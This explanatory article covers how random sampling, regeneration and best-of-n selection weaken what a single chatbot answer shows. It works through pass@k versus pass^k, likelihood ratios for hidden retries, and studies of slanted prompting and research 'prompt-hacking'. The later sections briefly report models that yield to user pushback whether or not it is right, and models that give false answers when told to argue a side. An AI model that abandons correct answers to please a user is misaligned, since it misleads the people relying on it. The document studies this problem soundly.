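# How regeneration and best-of-n selection weaken what a model's answer shows

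## Why one model answer is one draw among many

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compose their answers partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked. A chatbot's "regenerate" button replaces an answer with a new one to the same prompt, which lets a person keep asking until a good answer turns up. Best-of-n selection automates a similar process: a program generates n answers, a scorer ranks them, and only the top one reaches the reader. Either way, the reader sees one answer and may never learn that there were others, which usually makes that answer weaker evidence than it looks.

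### From probabilities to text

A model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling step draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then repeats the process for the next token. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred such draws. One complete answer is called a sample, or an attempt.

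Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draws are. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens that have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature T = 1, or odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which gives 2 to 1 and lowers the likelier token's chance to 67%. Halving it squares the odds, which gives 16 to 1 and raises that chance to 94%. A low temperature therefore makes the less likely token rarer but still possible. If an answer involves twenty such choices at T = 0.5, the model picks the likelier token all twenty times in only about 30% of attempts. Because the model computes each token from the text before it, one unusual word early on can also change the rest of the answer.

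At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the highest-scoring token each time. Even at this setting, the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs agreed for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 went on to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". This contradicts *Temperature*, Cohere's help page for developers, which states that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

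The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. When Thinking Machines kept the order the same regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a small speed test, though, the improved version still took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

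Queens is in New York City, so that fork did no harm. Forks matter more for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 real software faults, with automated tests to check whether each repair worked. Repeated runs on the same fault usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and then followed different strategies. At temperature 0, one agent solved 19.8% of the faults in its worst run and 25.2% in its best, although nothing had changed between runs. Another agent solved an average of 20.4% at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1, so reducing randomness can hurt performance even where it is possible.

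Developers mostly can't lower the temperature to make answers vary less with the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting from requests. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for the Opus models adds that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on the earlier models that accepted it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra.

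### Who chooses among the draws, and by what rule

A user, a developer or the program around a model can choose among the model's answers. A user can paste the same request into a new chat until a wedding toast comes out right. A developer preparing a launch video can record the model twenty times and publish the best take. The program around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, runs it in steps and may retry after a failure. A travel agent program, for example, might attempt a booking four times before it reports success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Retries are part of the scaffold, so they may account for some of an agent's success.

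Whoever chooses also needs a selection rule, and there are four common ones:

- Liking: a person reads five versions of a birthday poem and keeps the funniest.
- A score: a shop's support software drafts sixteen replies to a complaint, a second model rates each for helpfulness, and the customer gets the one with the highest rating. This is best-of-n with n = 16.
- A test: a coding assistant rewrites a function until it passes the project's unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one.
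- A vote: a homework app works a sum ten times and shows the most common final answer, a method that researchers call self-consistency and that helps only under certain conditions.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish rankers, which compare samples and pick the best, from verifiers, which accept or reject each sample on its own. If every sample is bad, a ranker still returns one of them, while a verifier can reject them all. How far to trust a verifier depends on its false positives, the wrong answers it accepts. A proof checker, which goes through a formal mathematical proof line by line, has none in the idealised case that Stroebl and colleagues call an oracle verifier. Unit tests and models acting as judges do have false positives.

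### Four claims that an answer can support

Say a friend posts a chatbot's solution to a chess puzzle, a forced mate in three moves that begins with a queen sacrifice. The post could be evidence for any of four claims:

1. The answer is true. The sacrifice does force mate.
2. The model usually says this. Most samples for this prompt would name the same line.
3. The model can do this. It is able to find the mate.
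4. The model does this reliably. It would find the mate nearly every time someone asked.

People switch between these without noticing. The friend who posts the solution as proof that the model "is good at chess" has probably moved from the third to the fourth.

A reader with a chessboard can check the answer by playing out the moves, so it doesn't matter whether the friend who posted it tried once or thirty times. A reader who can't check it has to rely on the model's track record and on how the answer was chosen. For that reader, the answer's weight as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the posted answer was if it is right than if it is wrong. The selection rule changes both probabilities.

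The second claim is only about how often the model gives an answer. If a model named the same losing move nine times out of ten, "it usually says this" would be true even though the answer is wrong. Liu (2026) similarly warns in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that repeated answers may agree because the model reliably solves the question or because it reliably makes the same mistake. A single answer that someone picked for its content is almost no evidence of how often the model gives it.

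For the third claim, a single success can be enough, however many failures came first, because the claim is that something exists. The success has to be real, not a false positive from a weak test, and the model has to reach it without a hint from the user in the prompt. It must also be hard to reach by luck. If the puzzle only requires picking the winning move from four options, a program that picks at random has a 90% chance of finding it within eight attempts. A full mating line that answers every defence is much harder to guess.

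The same success says little about the fourth claim, and here the difference is easy to calculate.

### pass@k and pass^k

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, and suppose that k attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others. Each fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

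pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 0.6 probability of success on each independent attempt at a task, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4^8, or 99.9%. The chance that all eight succeed, called pass^k (read "pass hat k") with k = 8, is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. With one attempt the two are equal. Someone who makes eight attempts and shows the best will almost certainly have a success to show, while someone who needs eight correct results in a row from the same model will almost certainly not get them.

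| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 94.2% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92.3% |

The middle column represents what a viewer sees when shown only the best of eight attempts. In it, a model that succeeds 60% of the time is practically indistinguishable from one that succeeds 99% of the time, and one that succeeds 30% of the time isn't far behind. The last column is what matters to a business with customers. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. In its example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three trials in a row right only about 42% of the time.

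*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name pass^k. It tests customer-service agents that have to follow a company's rules while talking to a simulated customer. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, succeeded on a single try about 61% of the time and on all eight tries about 25% of the time. The formula gives a much lower figure for all eight, 0.61^8, or about 1.9%.

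The gap arises because p describes a single task, while a benchmark score averages over many. Liu compares two extreme cases with the same average, say 60%. In the first, the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, so pass@8 is 99.9% and pass^8 is 1.7%, as before. In the second, the model always answers the same 60% of the questions correctly and always misses the rest, so pass@8 and pass^8 are both 60%. You can't tell the two cases apart from a single run through the questions, but you can with a second run, because the two runs disagree on about 48% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

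Real agents fall between these extremes. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If every task had been equally hard, the formulas would have given 87.9% and 0.5%. Using a benchmark's average in the formulas therefore exaggerates the gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. The worked example above applies only to a single prompt with a fixed success rate.

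Runs can also depend on each other. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another test of agents, notes that p^k is correct only for independent runs and that real runs often deviate from it. A scaffold that feeds the error message from a failed attempt into the next one makes the attempts dependent, usually on purpose.

Newer models still show a gap between occasional and consistent success. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave coding agents three attempts at each task. It used pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once, to measure capability, and pass^3, the share solved every time, to measure reliability. These correspond to the third and fourth claims. Pass^3 scores were a third to a half of pass@3 scores. Results were more mixed in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal, so it either solved a task on all three attempts or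 failed it on all three. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on one group and steadier on a second, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern, so reliability on one kind of task is poor evidence of reliability on another.

Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass^k and pass@k from repeated runs. If a model succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, they usually consider every possible group of k attempts from the n. The share of groups in which all attempts succeed, C(c, k) / C(n, k), estimates pass^k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One minus the share in which all attempts fail, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), estimates pass@k. With six successes in ten attempts and k = 3, there are 120 groups, of which 20 contain only successes and 4 contain only failures, so the estimates are 16.7% for pass^3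 and 96.7% for pass@3.

Estimating a model's success rate requires a record of its failures as well as its successes, and a person who posts one good answer has not kept one. Even a full record can mislead if it covers only a few runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that a perfect score over all the runs does not establish a success rate of 100%, just as a score of zero does not establish that the model can't do the task. An agent that fails one time in ten still has a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts.

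## How hidden attempts change the weight of an answer

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a clause in the lease is invalid, gets a yes and forwards it to the landlord. The landlord can't check the law but knows roughly how often the model answers yes about clauses like this one. It does so with probability p = 0.8 when the clause is invalid and q = 0.3 when it is valid. The weight of the forwarded yes depends on these two numbers and on how many times the tenant was willing to ask.

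### A yes found within n tries

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the tenant asked once and would have forwarded whatever answer the model gave, the likelihood ratio is p/q = 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. A landlord who started at even odds should now put the chance that the clause is invalid at 73%.

Now suppose the tenant was willing to ask up to n times and forward the first yes. The landlord sees the same message but learns something weaker from it, namely that at least one of up to n attempts produced a yes. By the pass@k formula, with a yes in place of a success, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^n if the clause is invalid and 1 − (1 − q)^n if it is valid. The likelihood ratio is therefore

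[1 − (1 − p)^n] / [1 − (1 − q)^n]

| Tries allowed | Chance of a yes if the clause is invalid | Chance of a yes if it is valid | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is invalid, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 1.88 | 65% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 83.2% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.2% | 1.03 | 51% |

Extra tries raise both chances, but the first starts at 80% and can rise by at most 20 points, while the second rises from 30% to 97% with ten tries. A tenant with no case will then nearly always have a yes to forward. As n increases, both chances approach 1 for any p and q above zero, so their ratio does too.

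Here n is the number of tries the tenant was willing to make, which may be more than the number actually made. A tenant who would have asked ten times but got a yes at once sends the same message as one who needed nine tries. A landlord who sees only the message has to give both the same weight.

How quickly hidden tries weaken the evidence depends on how often the model says yes to a false claim. If it said yes to valid clauses only 1% of the time, a yes on a single try would have a ratio of 80. With ten hidden tries the ratio would fall to about 10, and with a hundred to 1.6. The evidence also weakens more slowly when yeses are rare for true and false claims alike. With p = 0.08 and q = 0.03, a single yes has the same ratio of 2.67 as before, but ten tries only lower it to 2.15. If q is exactly zero, as with the approval of an ideal proof checker, a yes proves the claim no matter how many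 failed tries came before it.

The same formula appears in medical statistics. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) considers several teams that study the same question independently while readers notice only an isolated positive result. Here p is a study's power, the chance that it detects a real effect, and q is the chance that it reports an effect that doesn't exist, usually 5%. With a power of 60%, one positive study has a likelihood ratio of 12. If readers know only that at least one of ten teams found the effect, the ratio is about 2.5. This is true even if no team hides anything or knows that the others exist. Likewise, if a hundred tenants each ask a chatbot once and only those who get a yes post about it, the posts are a selected sample even though nobody pressed "regenerate".

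### What a full record restores

If the tenant forwards every answer, the landlord can multiply the ratios. Each yes multiplies the odds by 2.67 and each no by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so a no hurts the tenant's case more than a yes helps it. Four noes followed by a yes multiply the odds by (0.2/0.7)^4 × 2.67, or about 0.018. Starting from even odds, the chance that the clause is invalid is then under 2%. A landlord who saw only the yes and took it for a first answer would have put the chance at 73%.

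The next table shows what can happen to a tenant who stops at the first yes and gives up after five tries.

| First yes | Chance if the clause is invalid | Chance if it is valid | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| Attempt 2 | 16% | 21% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Attempt 3 | 3.2% | 14.7% | 0.22 | 18% |
| Attempt 4 | 0.64% | 10.3% | 0.062 | 6% |
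| Attempt 5 | 0.13% | 7.2% | 0.018 | 2% |
| None in five | 0.03% | 16.8% | 0.002 | 0.2% |

If the tenant hides the noes, the landlord can't tell the first five rows apart. Their chances add up to 99.97% and 83.2%, which gives the ratio of 1.20 from the earlier table. That ratio is right given what the landlord knows, but it is too low for a yes on the first attempt and far too high for a yes on the fifth. If the tenant honestly said that this was the first answer, the ratio would return to 2.67. If the tenant doesn't say how many attempts there were, and the landlord is sure that the tenant would have mentioned a first-attempt yes, only rows two to five remain, with a combined ratio of 0.38 and a probability of 27%.

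Stopping at the first yes does not change the weight of a full record, even though the last answer is always the one the tenant wanted. The probability of four noes and then a yes is (1 − p)^4 × p whether the tenant meant to stop at the first yes, had planned on five attempts or ran out of free messages. The decision to carry on after the fourth no depended only on answers that the landlord can also see, so given those answers it was just as likely with a valid clause as with an invalid one, and it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. A decision based on private information would not cancel, for instance if the tenant stopped because a lawyer rang after the fifth answer to say that there was no point in going on.

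A full record also limits what a persistent tenant can achieve by choosing when to stop. If the clause is valid, the next answer multiplies the running ratio by 2.67 with probability 0.3 and by 0.29 with probability 0.7. The average multiplier is exactly 1, so the tenant is like a gambler in a fair game, who can't gain on average by choosing when to leave. The record therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in favour of a false claim, however long the tenant keeps asking. A tenant who hides the noes has a 97% chance of getting a yes to present for a false claim within ten tries.

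Stopping at the first yes does distort the apparent frequency of yeses. Suppose many tenants with valid clauses each ask the model until they get a yes, and someone averages the share of yeses across their records. If 30% of the model's answers are yes, that average will be about 52%, because every record ends in a yes and many are short. Pooling all the answers before calculating the share avoids the error.

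A full record can also make a claim stronger. Two yeses out of two give a ratio of 7.1, and three out of three give 19. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) likewise argue in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis, that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. They also cite a survey that shows how rarely isolated findings hold up. Only six of the 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases that researchers had studied at least three times replicated consistently.

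All these calculations assume that attempts are independent given the truth, so a landlord who knew whether the clause was valid could not use one answer to help predict the next. This assumption overstates the evidence from repeated answers. Ten yeses out of ten would come to more than 18,000 to 1, but a model that has picked up a popular legal myth may repeat it ten times. In the extreme case where a model always gives the same answer to the same question, ten reported yeses are no stronger evidence than one. Hidden retries also do no harm in that case, because a tenant who gets a no will get a no every time.

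### The clever arguer

The tenant who forwards a single yes has not lied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, examines this kind of truthful but one-sided speaker in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. In the essay, a "clever arguer" is paid to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but allows omissions. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. Given enough such signs to choose from, the arguer could lead a buyer who takes each one at face value to believe anything. The signs are still real evidence, though, so ignoring them all would also be a mistake.

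Yudkowsky suggests asking what process led a speaker to say what they said. In his example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two biases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky notes that the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

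If the speaker picked those three flips before tossing the coin, each head doubles the odds that the coin is biased toward heads, and the probability that it is becomes 89%. If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the report is weak evidence, because even the tails-biased coin gives three or more heads in ten flips 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.42 and the probability 59%. If the speaker always names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability drops to 6%.

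Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing an unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. People who care enough about a dispute to be annoyed by an argument probably know their own side's best points already. They have no reason to suppose that the other side is hiding more facts that would support their view, so the blue stamp still counts as evidence. Someone new to the question who has heard only one side has much more reason for caution. Under the formula, too, selected evidence is weak but not worthless, because the ratio for a hidden search stays above 1 at every finite n as long as p is greater than q.

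If a clever arguer who could pick the best evidence still offers very little, there was probably little to find. In the last row of the table above, for example, a tenant who asks five times and never gets a yes almost certainly has a valid clause.

Courts deal with clever arguers by hearing one from each side. Yudkowsky thinks this is nearly as good as having one curious inquirer, at least when there are only two boxes to choose between. It works less well for bare yes-or-no answers. Suppose the tenant and the landlord search the same ten samples, one for a yes and the other for a no. They both succeed 89% of the time if the clause is invalid and 97% of the time if it is valid. One answer of each kind therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.92, which is very weak evidence. The judge needs to know how many of the ten answers were yes.

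### The selection rule is part of the evidence

Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, knowing that one door leads to a room with $100,000 and the other two lead to empty rooms. The host opens door 2, showing an empty room, and offers a switch to door 3.

A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The contestant would see the same room under each of the following three rules, but the value of switching depends on which rule the host follows. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch. The host had to open door 2 if the money is behind door 3, but would have opened it only half the time if the money is behind door 1, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of door 3. If the host always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, the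 money is equally likely to be behind either remaining door. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching is certain to lose.

A shown answer works in the same way. Say the tenant draws five samples and the landlord sees one of them, a yes. If the tenant always shows the first sample, the ratio is 2.67. If the tenant shows a yes whenever there is one, the ratio falls to 1.20. Selection can also make an answer much stronger, if the person selecting was looking for reasons to doubt it. Say the tenant is afraid of an expensive lawsuit and shows a no whenever there is one. A yes then means that all five samples were yeses, and the ratio is (0.8/0.3)^5, or about 135.

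Readers seldom know n, but they can average over its possible values. Suppose the landlord thinks it equally likely that the tenant allowed one try or ten. The correct method is to average the chance of a yes over those two cases, first assuming the clause is invalid and then assuming it is valid, and divide the first average by the second. The average is 90% if the clause is invalid and 63.6% if it is valid. The ratio is 1.42, which gives a 59% probability that the clause is invalid.

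A tenant with ten tries is more likely to end up with a yes to forward, so once a yes arrives, the landlord should put the chance of ten tries at 64%. Simply averaging the two ratios, 2.67 and 1.03, gives 1.85, which is too high because it treats the two values of n as still equally likely.

This method assumes that n doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, which may be wrong if the sender knows more than the reader. A tenant who suspects that the clause is valid may plan for more tries. If tenants with a good case ask once and tenants with a bad case ask up to ten times, the first group has an 80% chance of getting a yes and the second has a 97% chance. The ratio is 0.82, so a yes becomes slight evidence against the claim.

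Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, study a sender who pays for each draw, keeps the number of draws secret and shows only the highest result. They find that when the sender knows the truth, the choice of sample size can make the best draw either more or less informative. If high results are almost as likely in the bad state as in the good one, a sender in the bad state has an incentive to draw more, which makes the best draw less informative. The sender gains nothing on average from these draws, because the beliefs of a reader who reasons correctly must average out to the starting belief.

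### When the best of several draws is more informative

Selection can also help a reader when the evidence is a score. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares how much a decision maker learns from the highest results in a larger set with how much they learn from the same number of random results. In the simplest case, each result is the unknown truth plus random noise, and the decision maker sees one result and knows how many draws it came from. If the noise is normal (follows a bell curve), the best of several draws is more informative than a random draw, and it becomes more informative as the number of draws increases.

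Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a translation model's true ability is 50 or 60 points, and both are equally likely. Each sample translation's score is the model's ability plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The publisher accepts the model if the score is high enough.

| Translation shown | Wrong decisions if the publisher knows how it was chosen | Wrong decisions if the publisher takes it for a random one |
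|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 31% | 31% |
| Best of 2 | 27% | 31% |
| Best of 10 | 19% | 49% |

The middle column improves because the best of ten is more predictable than a single draw. On average it scores about 15 points above the model's true ability, but its standard deviation is only 5.9 points instead of 10. The best of ten is rarely very low, because all ten samples would have to be bad, and it is rarely far above its average, because a bell curve thins out quickly at the top. An informed publisher corrects for the 15 points by raising the passing score from 55 to about 69.5, and then has a more precise measurement than a single draw would give.

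The discussion paper behind the article, *Strategic Sample Selection* (2017, revised 2020), gives the exact condition under which extra draws help when only one result is shown. Let F(ε) be the probability that the noise is at most ε. Extra draws help if the logarithm of −log F(ε) is a concave function of ε (it bends downwards) and hurt if it is convex. The boundary between the two cases is the Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)), for which that logarithm is a straight line. All k draws fall below ε with probability F(ε)^k, which for Gumbel noise equals F(ε − log k). The best of k draws therefore has the distribution of a single draw shifted up by log k. A reader who knows k can subtract the shift, which leaves a result exactly as informative as a single draw.

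Normal and logistic noise meet the condition for selection to help. With exponential noise, which thins out more slowly at the top than normal noise, selection hurts. The best of ten draws then has a standard deviation about 24% larger than that of a single draw. With normal noise, the uncertainty left by the best draw shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows without limit, but it shrinks slowly. In the translation example, the best of a hundred samples still has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

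None of this makes the tenant's "yes" stronger evidence. In the translation example, a better model's scores are higher across the whole range, so its best result is usually higher than a weaker model's best. But the best answer a tenant can get is "yes", whether or not the clause is valid. A grader that gives nearly every polished answer 10 out of 10 has the same weakness, because good and bad models can both reach the top mark with enough tries.

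In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) give an example in which a researcher tests a drug on one patient in each of two cities and reports only the better result. Each result is the patient's baseline health plus the drug's effect in that city. Baseline health and effect are each 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely. A regulator wants to know the drug's average effect across the two cities and, before seeing any evidence, expects it to be 0.5.

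If a randomly chosen city has a result of 2, the regulator should expect an average effect of 0.75. If the 2 was selected as the better of two cities' results, the regulator should expect 0.71. A random 1 leaves the expected effect at 0.5, but a selected 1 lowers it to 0.375. After a random 0, the expected effect is 0.25. After a selected 0, it is 0, because the drug failed in both cities.

Whether the regulator gains or loses therefore depends on the standard for approval. A regulator who requires an expected effect of at least 0.73 could approve the drug after a random result of 2 but can never approve it after a selected result, which leaves both the regulator and the researcher worse off. A regulator who approves any drug with an expected effect above 0.2 would approve after every random result but can reject the drug after a selected result of 0, so selection helps by making a bad result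 more convincing.

Uncertainty about the number of draws reduces the benefit of selection for scores. A 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* includes a case with normal noise and an equal chance of one draw or two. The decision maker does worse than if they knew the number, but often still better than with a random draw, unless they strongly favored acceptance from the start. With Gumbel noise, any uncertainty about the number of draws only hurts the decision maker.

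A reader who doesn't suspect selection will usually do worse, as the last column of the translation table shows. For example, a publisher who keeps the passing score at 55 accepts 97.5% of the weaker models when the vendor shows the best of ten. The tie between a random sample and the best of two follows from a result by Di Tillio and colleagues. They prove that if the noise is symmetric and the reader was undecided beforehand, showing the best of two causes exactly as much harm through extra wrong acceptances as it prevents through fewer wrong rejections.

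An unsuspecting reader can even gain from selection if they were sceptical enough to begin with. When the noise is normally distributed, a sceptic sets a passing score so high that a weak model seldom reaches it even with two tries, while a strong model reaches it noticeably more often. The more hidden draws there are, the more sceptical the reader has to be to gain. Real readers may also fall somewhere between the informed and the unsuspecting. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* describes a laboratory version of a related game in which people in the evaluator's role departed significantly from the theory's predictions.

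## Users and researchers who rerun a prompt until it gives the answer they want

So far, the tenant could try again only by resending the same question and hoping for a different answer. In practice, someone who dislikes an answer has other options, some of which make the answer they want more likely.

Say the tenant asks whether the clause is valid and the chatbot says it is. Because this is bad news, the tenant reads the answer closely, decides it missed the point and asks again, adding how unreasonable the landlord has been. The second answer also favours the landlord, but the third says the clause is probably void. The tenant reads it with relief, finds nothing to object to and stops. The tenant may have been sincere throughout, but rejected every answer until one was favourable.

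Asking again is reasonable if the first answer contains a mistake. A tenant in Leeds who notices that the chatbot cited Californian law should reject the answer whichever side it favours. The tenant's decision to ask again is biased if they would have accepted a favourable answer based on the same law.

### Three ways to ask again

Pressing "regenerate", or pasting the same prompt into a new chat, samples a new answer. The prompt hasn't changed, so the model is as likely to answer yes as it was before.

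Rewording a prompt can reveal the answer the user wants. If a tenant writes "Explain why this clause is invalid," a model that follows the lead will more often answer that the clause is invalid, whether or not it is. As with extra tries, the chance of that answer can rise more if the clause is valid, because it starts lower.

When the tenant pushes back with "Are you sure? A friend of mine says it's void," the same conversation continues, so the model's second answer depends on both its first answer of no and the tenant's objection. The model may correct a real mistake, or it may just yield. If it yields to every objection, right or wrong, its change of answer gives the tenant no information about the lease.

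The next table compares the three. In each row, the tenant first asks the neutral question and tries once more only if the answer is no. The chances for a fresh draw are the same as before, and the others are invented for illustration.

| Second try | Chance that it gives a yes if the clause is invalid | Chance if it is valid | Likelihood ratio of a yes from either try | Probability that the clause is invalid, from even odds |
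|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 80% | 30% | 1.88 | 65% |
| Pushback | 70% | 50% | 1.45 | 59% |
| Leading rewording | 95% | 85% | 1.11 | 53% |

In this case, rewording the prompt once in a leading way weakens the answer as evidence more than rerunning the same prompt four more times, which left a ratio of 1.20. The landlord therefore needs to know both how many times the tenant tried and what the tenant typed each time.

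The finished conversation may not show any of this. Regenerating an answer or editing an earlier message starts a new branch, and the app may let the user return to the old ones. A screenshot shows only the branch on the screen, and a shared transcript may also leave out the others. If the tenant opened a new chat for each attempt, even the complete transcript of the last one looks like a first try. Pushback is easier to spot because the objection appears above the answer, but the tenant can crop it out. The tenant can also learn from the failed conversation which wording works, then use it in a new one.

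### What is known about how people ask

There seems to be no public figure for how many users regenerate a factual answer because they hoped for a different one. Chatbot companies could count regenerations in their logs, but the count would include people who found an answer dull, too long or cut short. Counts from image generators would help even less, because someone who asks for a fifth picture of a castle is choosing by taste, not between factual claims. A useful study would have to ask users which answer they hope for before they enter the prompt.

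One experiment recorded this, although it measured slanted questions rather than retries. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans for their views on a disputed policy, such as universal health care or the cancellation of student debt. Each participant then researched the topic with a conventional search engine, a chatbot built on GPT-4 or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic. Participants had to make at least three queries before writing a short essay. Coders who didn't know which system a person had used sorted the queries by whether they leaned towards the person's existing view, against it or neither.

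With the search engine, the share of queries that leaned towards the person's view exceeded the share that leaned against it by 1.5 percentage points. With the chatbots, the gap was 15 points without links and 16 with them. A supporter of universal health care who asks only about its benefits can get an accurate answer the first time and still see only one side of the case, so people can select the answer they want without rerunning a prompt.

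The effect on opinions was less clear. The participants' stated views didn't shift, and their essays leaned equally towards the participants' own views in all three groups. But chatbot users reacted more one-sidedly to two new articles afterwards. On a five-point scale, they agreed with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users. Participants made 3.4 queries on average, barely more than the required three, so the study can't show how long people keep asking without a minimum.

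A second experiment measured how far slanted prompts move the answers. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) ran 160 prompts ten times each on six models. The prompts covered ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and each stated a personal belief and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half also told the model to focus either on reasons that supported the belief or on reasons that challenged it. The design was symmetrical, so a model that ignored the slant would side with it exactly 50% of the time.

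Merely stating a belief made little difference, and the answers sided with it in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the topic. Instructing the models to support or challenge the belief had a much larger effect, and the answers followed the instruction in 63% to 84% of cases. The models also differed, with Gemini 3 Pro following the instruction 84% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 59%. Having a model reason for longer made no consistent difference.

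The results for factual topics show how this affects p and q. On whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, the models followed the instruction 75% of the time. Half of those prompts pushed towards the true answer and half towards the false one. Even if the models always gave the true answer when pushed towards it, they must have given the false answer at least half the time when pushed the other way. A wanted answer obtained like this has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, even though the question is easy. By the same arithmetic, the models gave the false answer to at least 36% of the prompts that pushed them to deny that gravity makes objects fall.

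The instruction asked for one-sided reasons, so a model that gave one of those false answers might have treated the final yes or no as part of the one-sided argument. Some defended a no by citing curved surfaces, where the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. But a person who sees only the yes or no can't tell whether the model was arguing a side or giving its own judgment. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Neither experiment tested pushback after an answer, so the table above still relies on a guess about how often a current model yields to it.

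### Prompt-hacking in research

Researchers may also be tempted to rerun a prompt until it gives the answer they want, and more is at stake for them because a language model can now do much of the work that produces their data. P-hacking is the older version of this problem. It means trying different analyses of the same data until one reaches statistical significance, usually defined as a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

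Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, describe a language-model equivalent of p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps adjusting the prompt until the output supports the desired conclusion. They also coin the term PARKing, "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", for starting with a hypothesis and changing the prompt until the results agree with it. Drawing on an earlier article by Meredith Ringel Morris, they list what researchers typically leave out of their papers, including how many prompts failed, how the successful one differed and whether slightly different wording would have changed the result.

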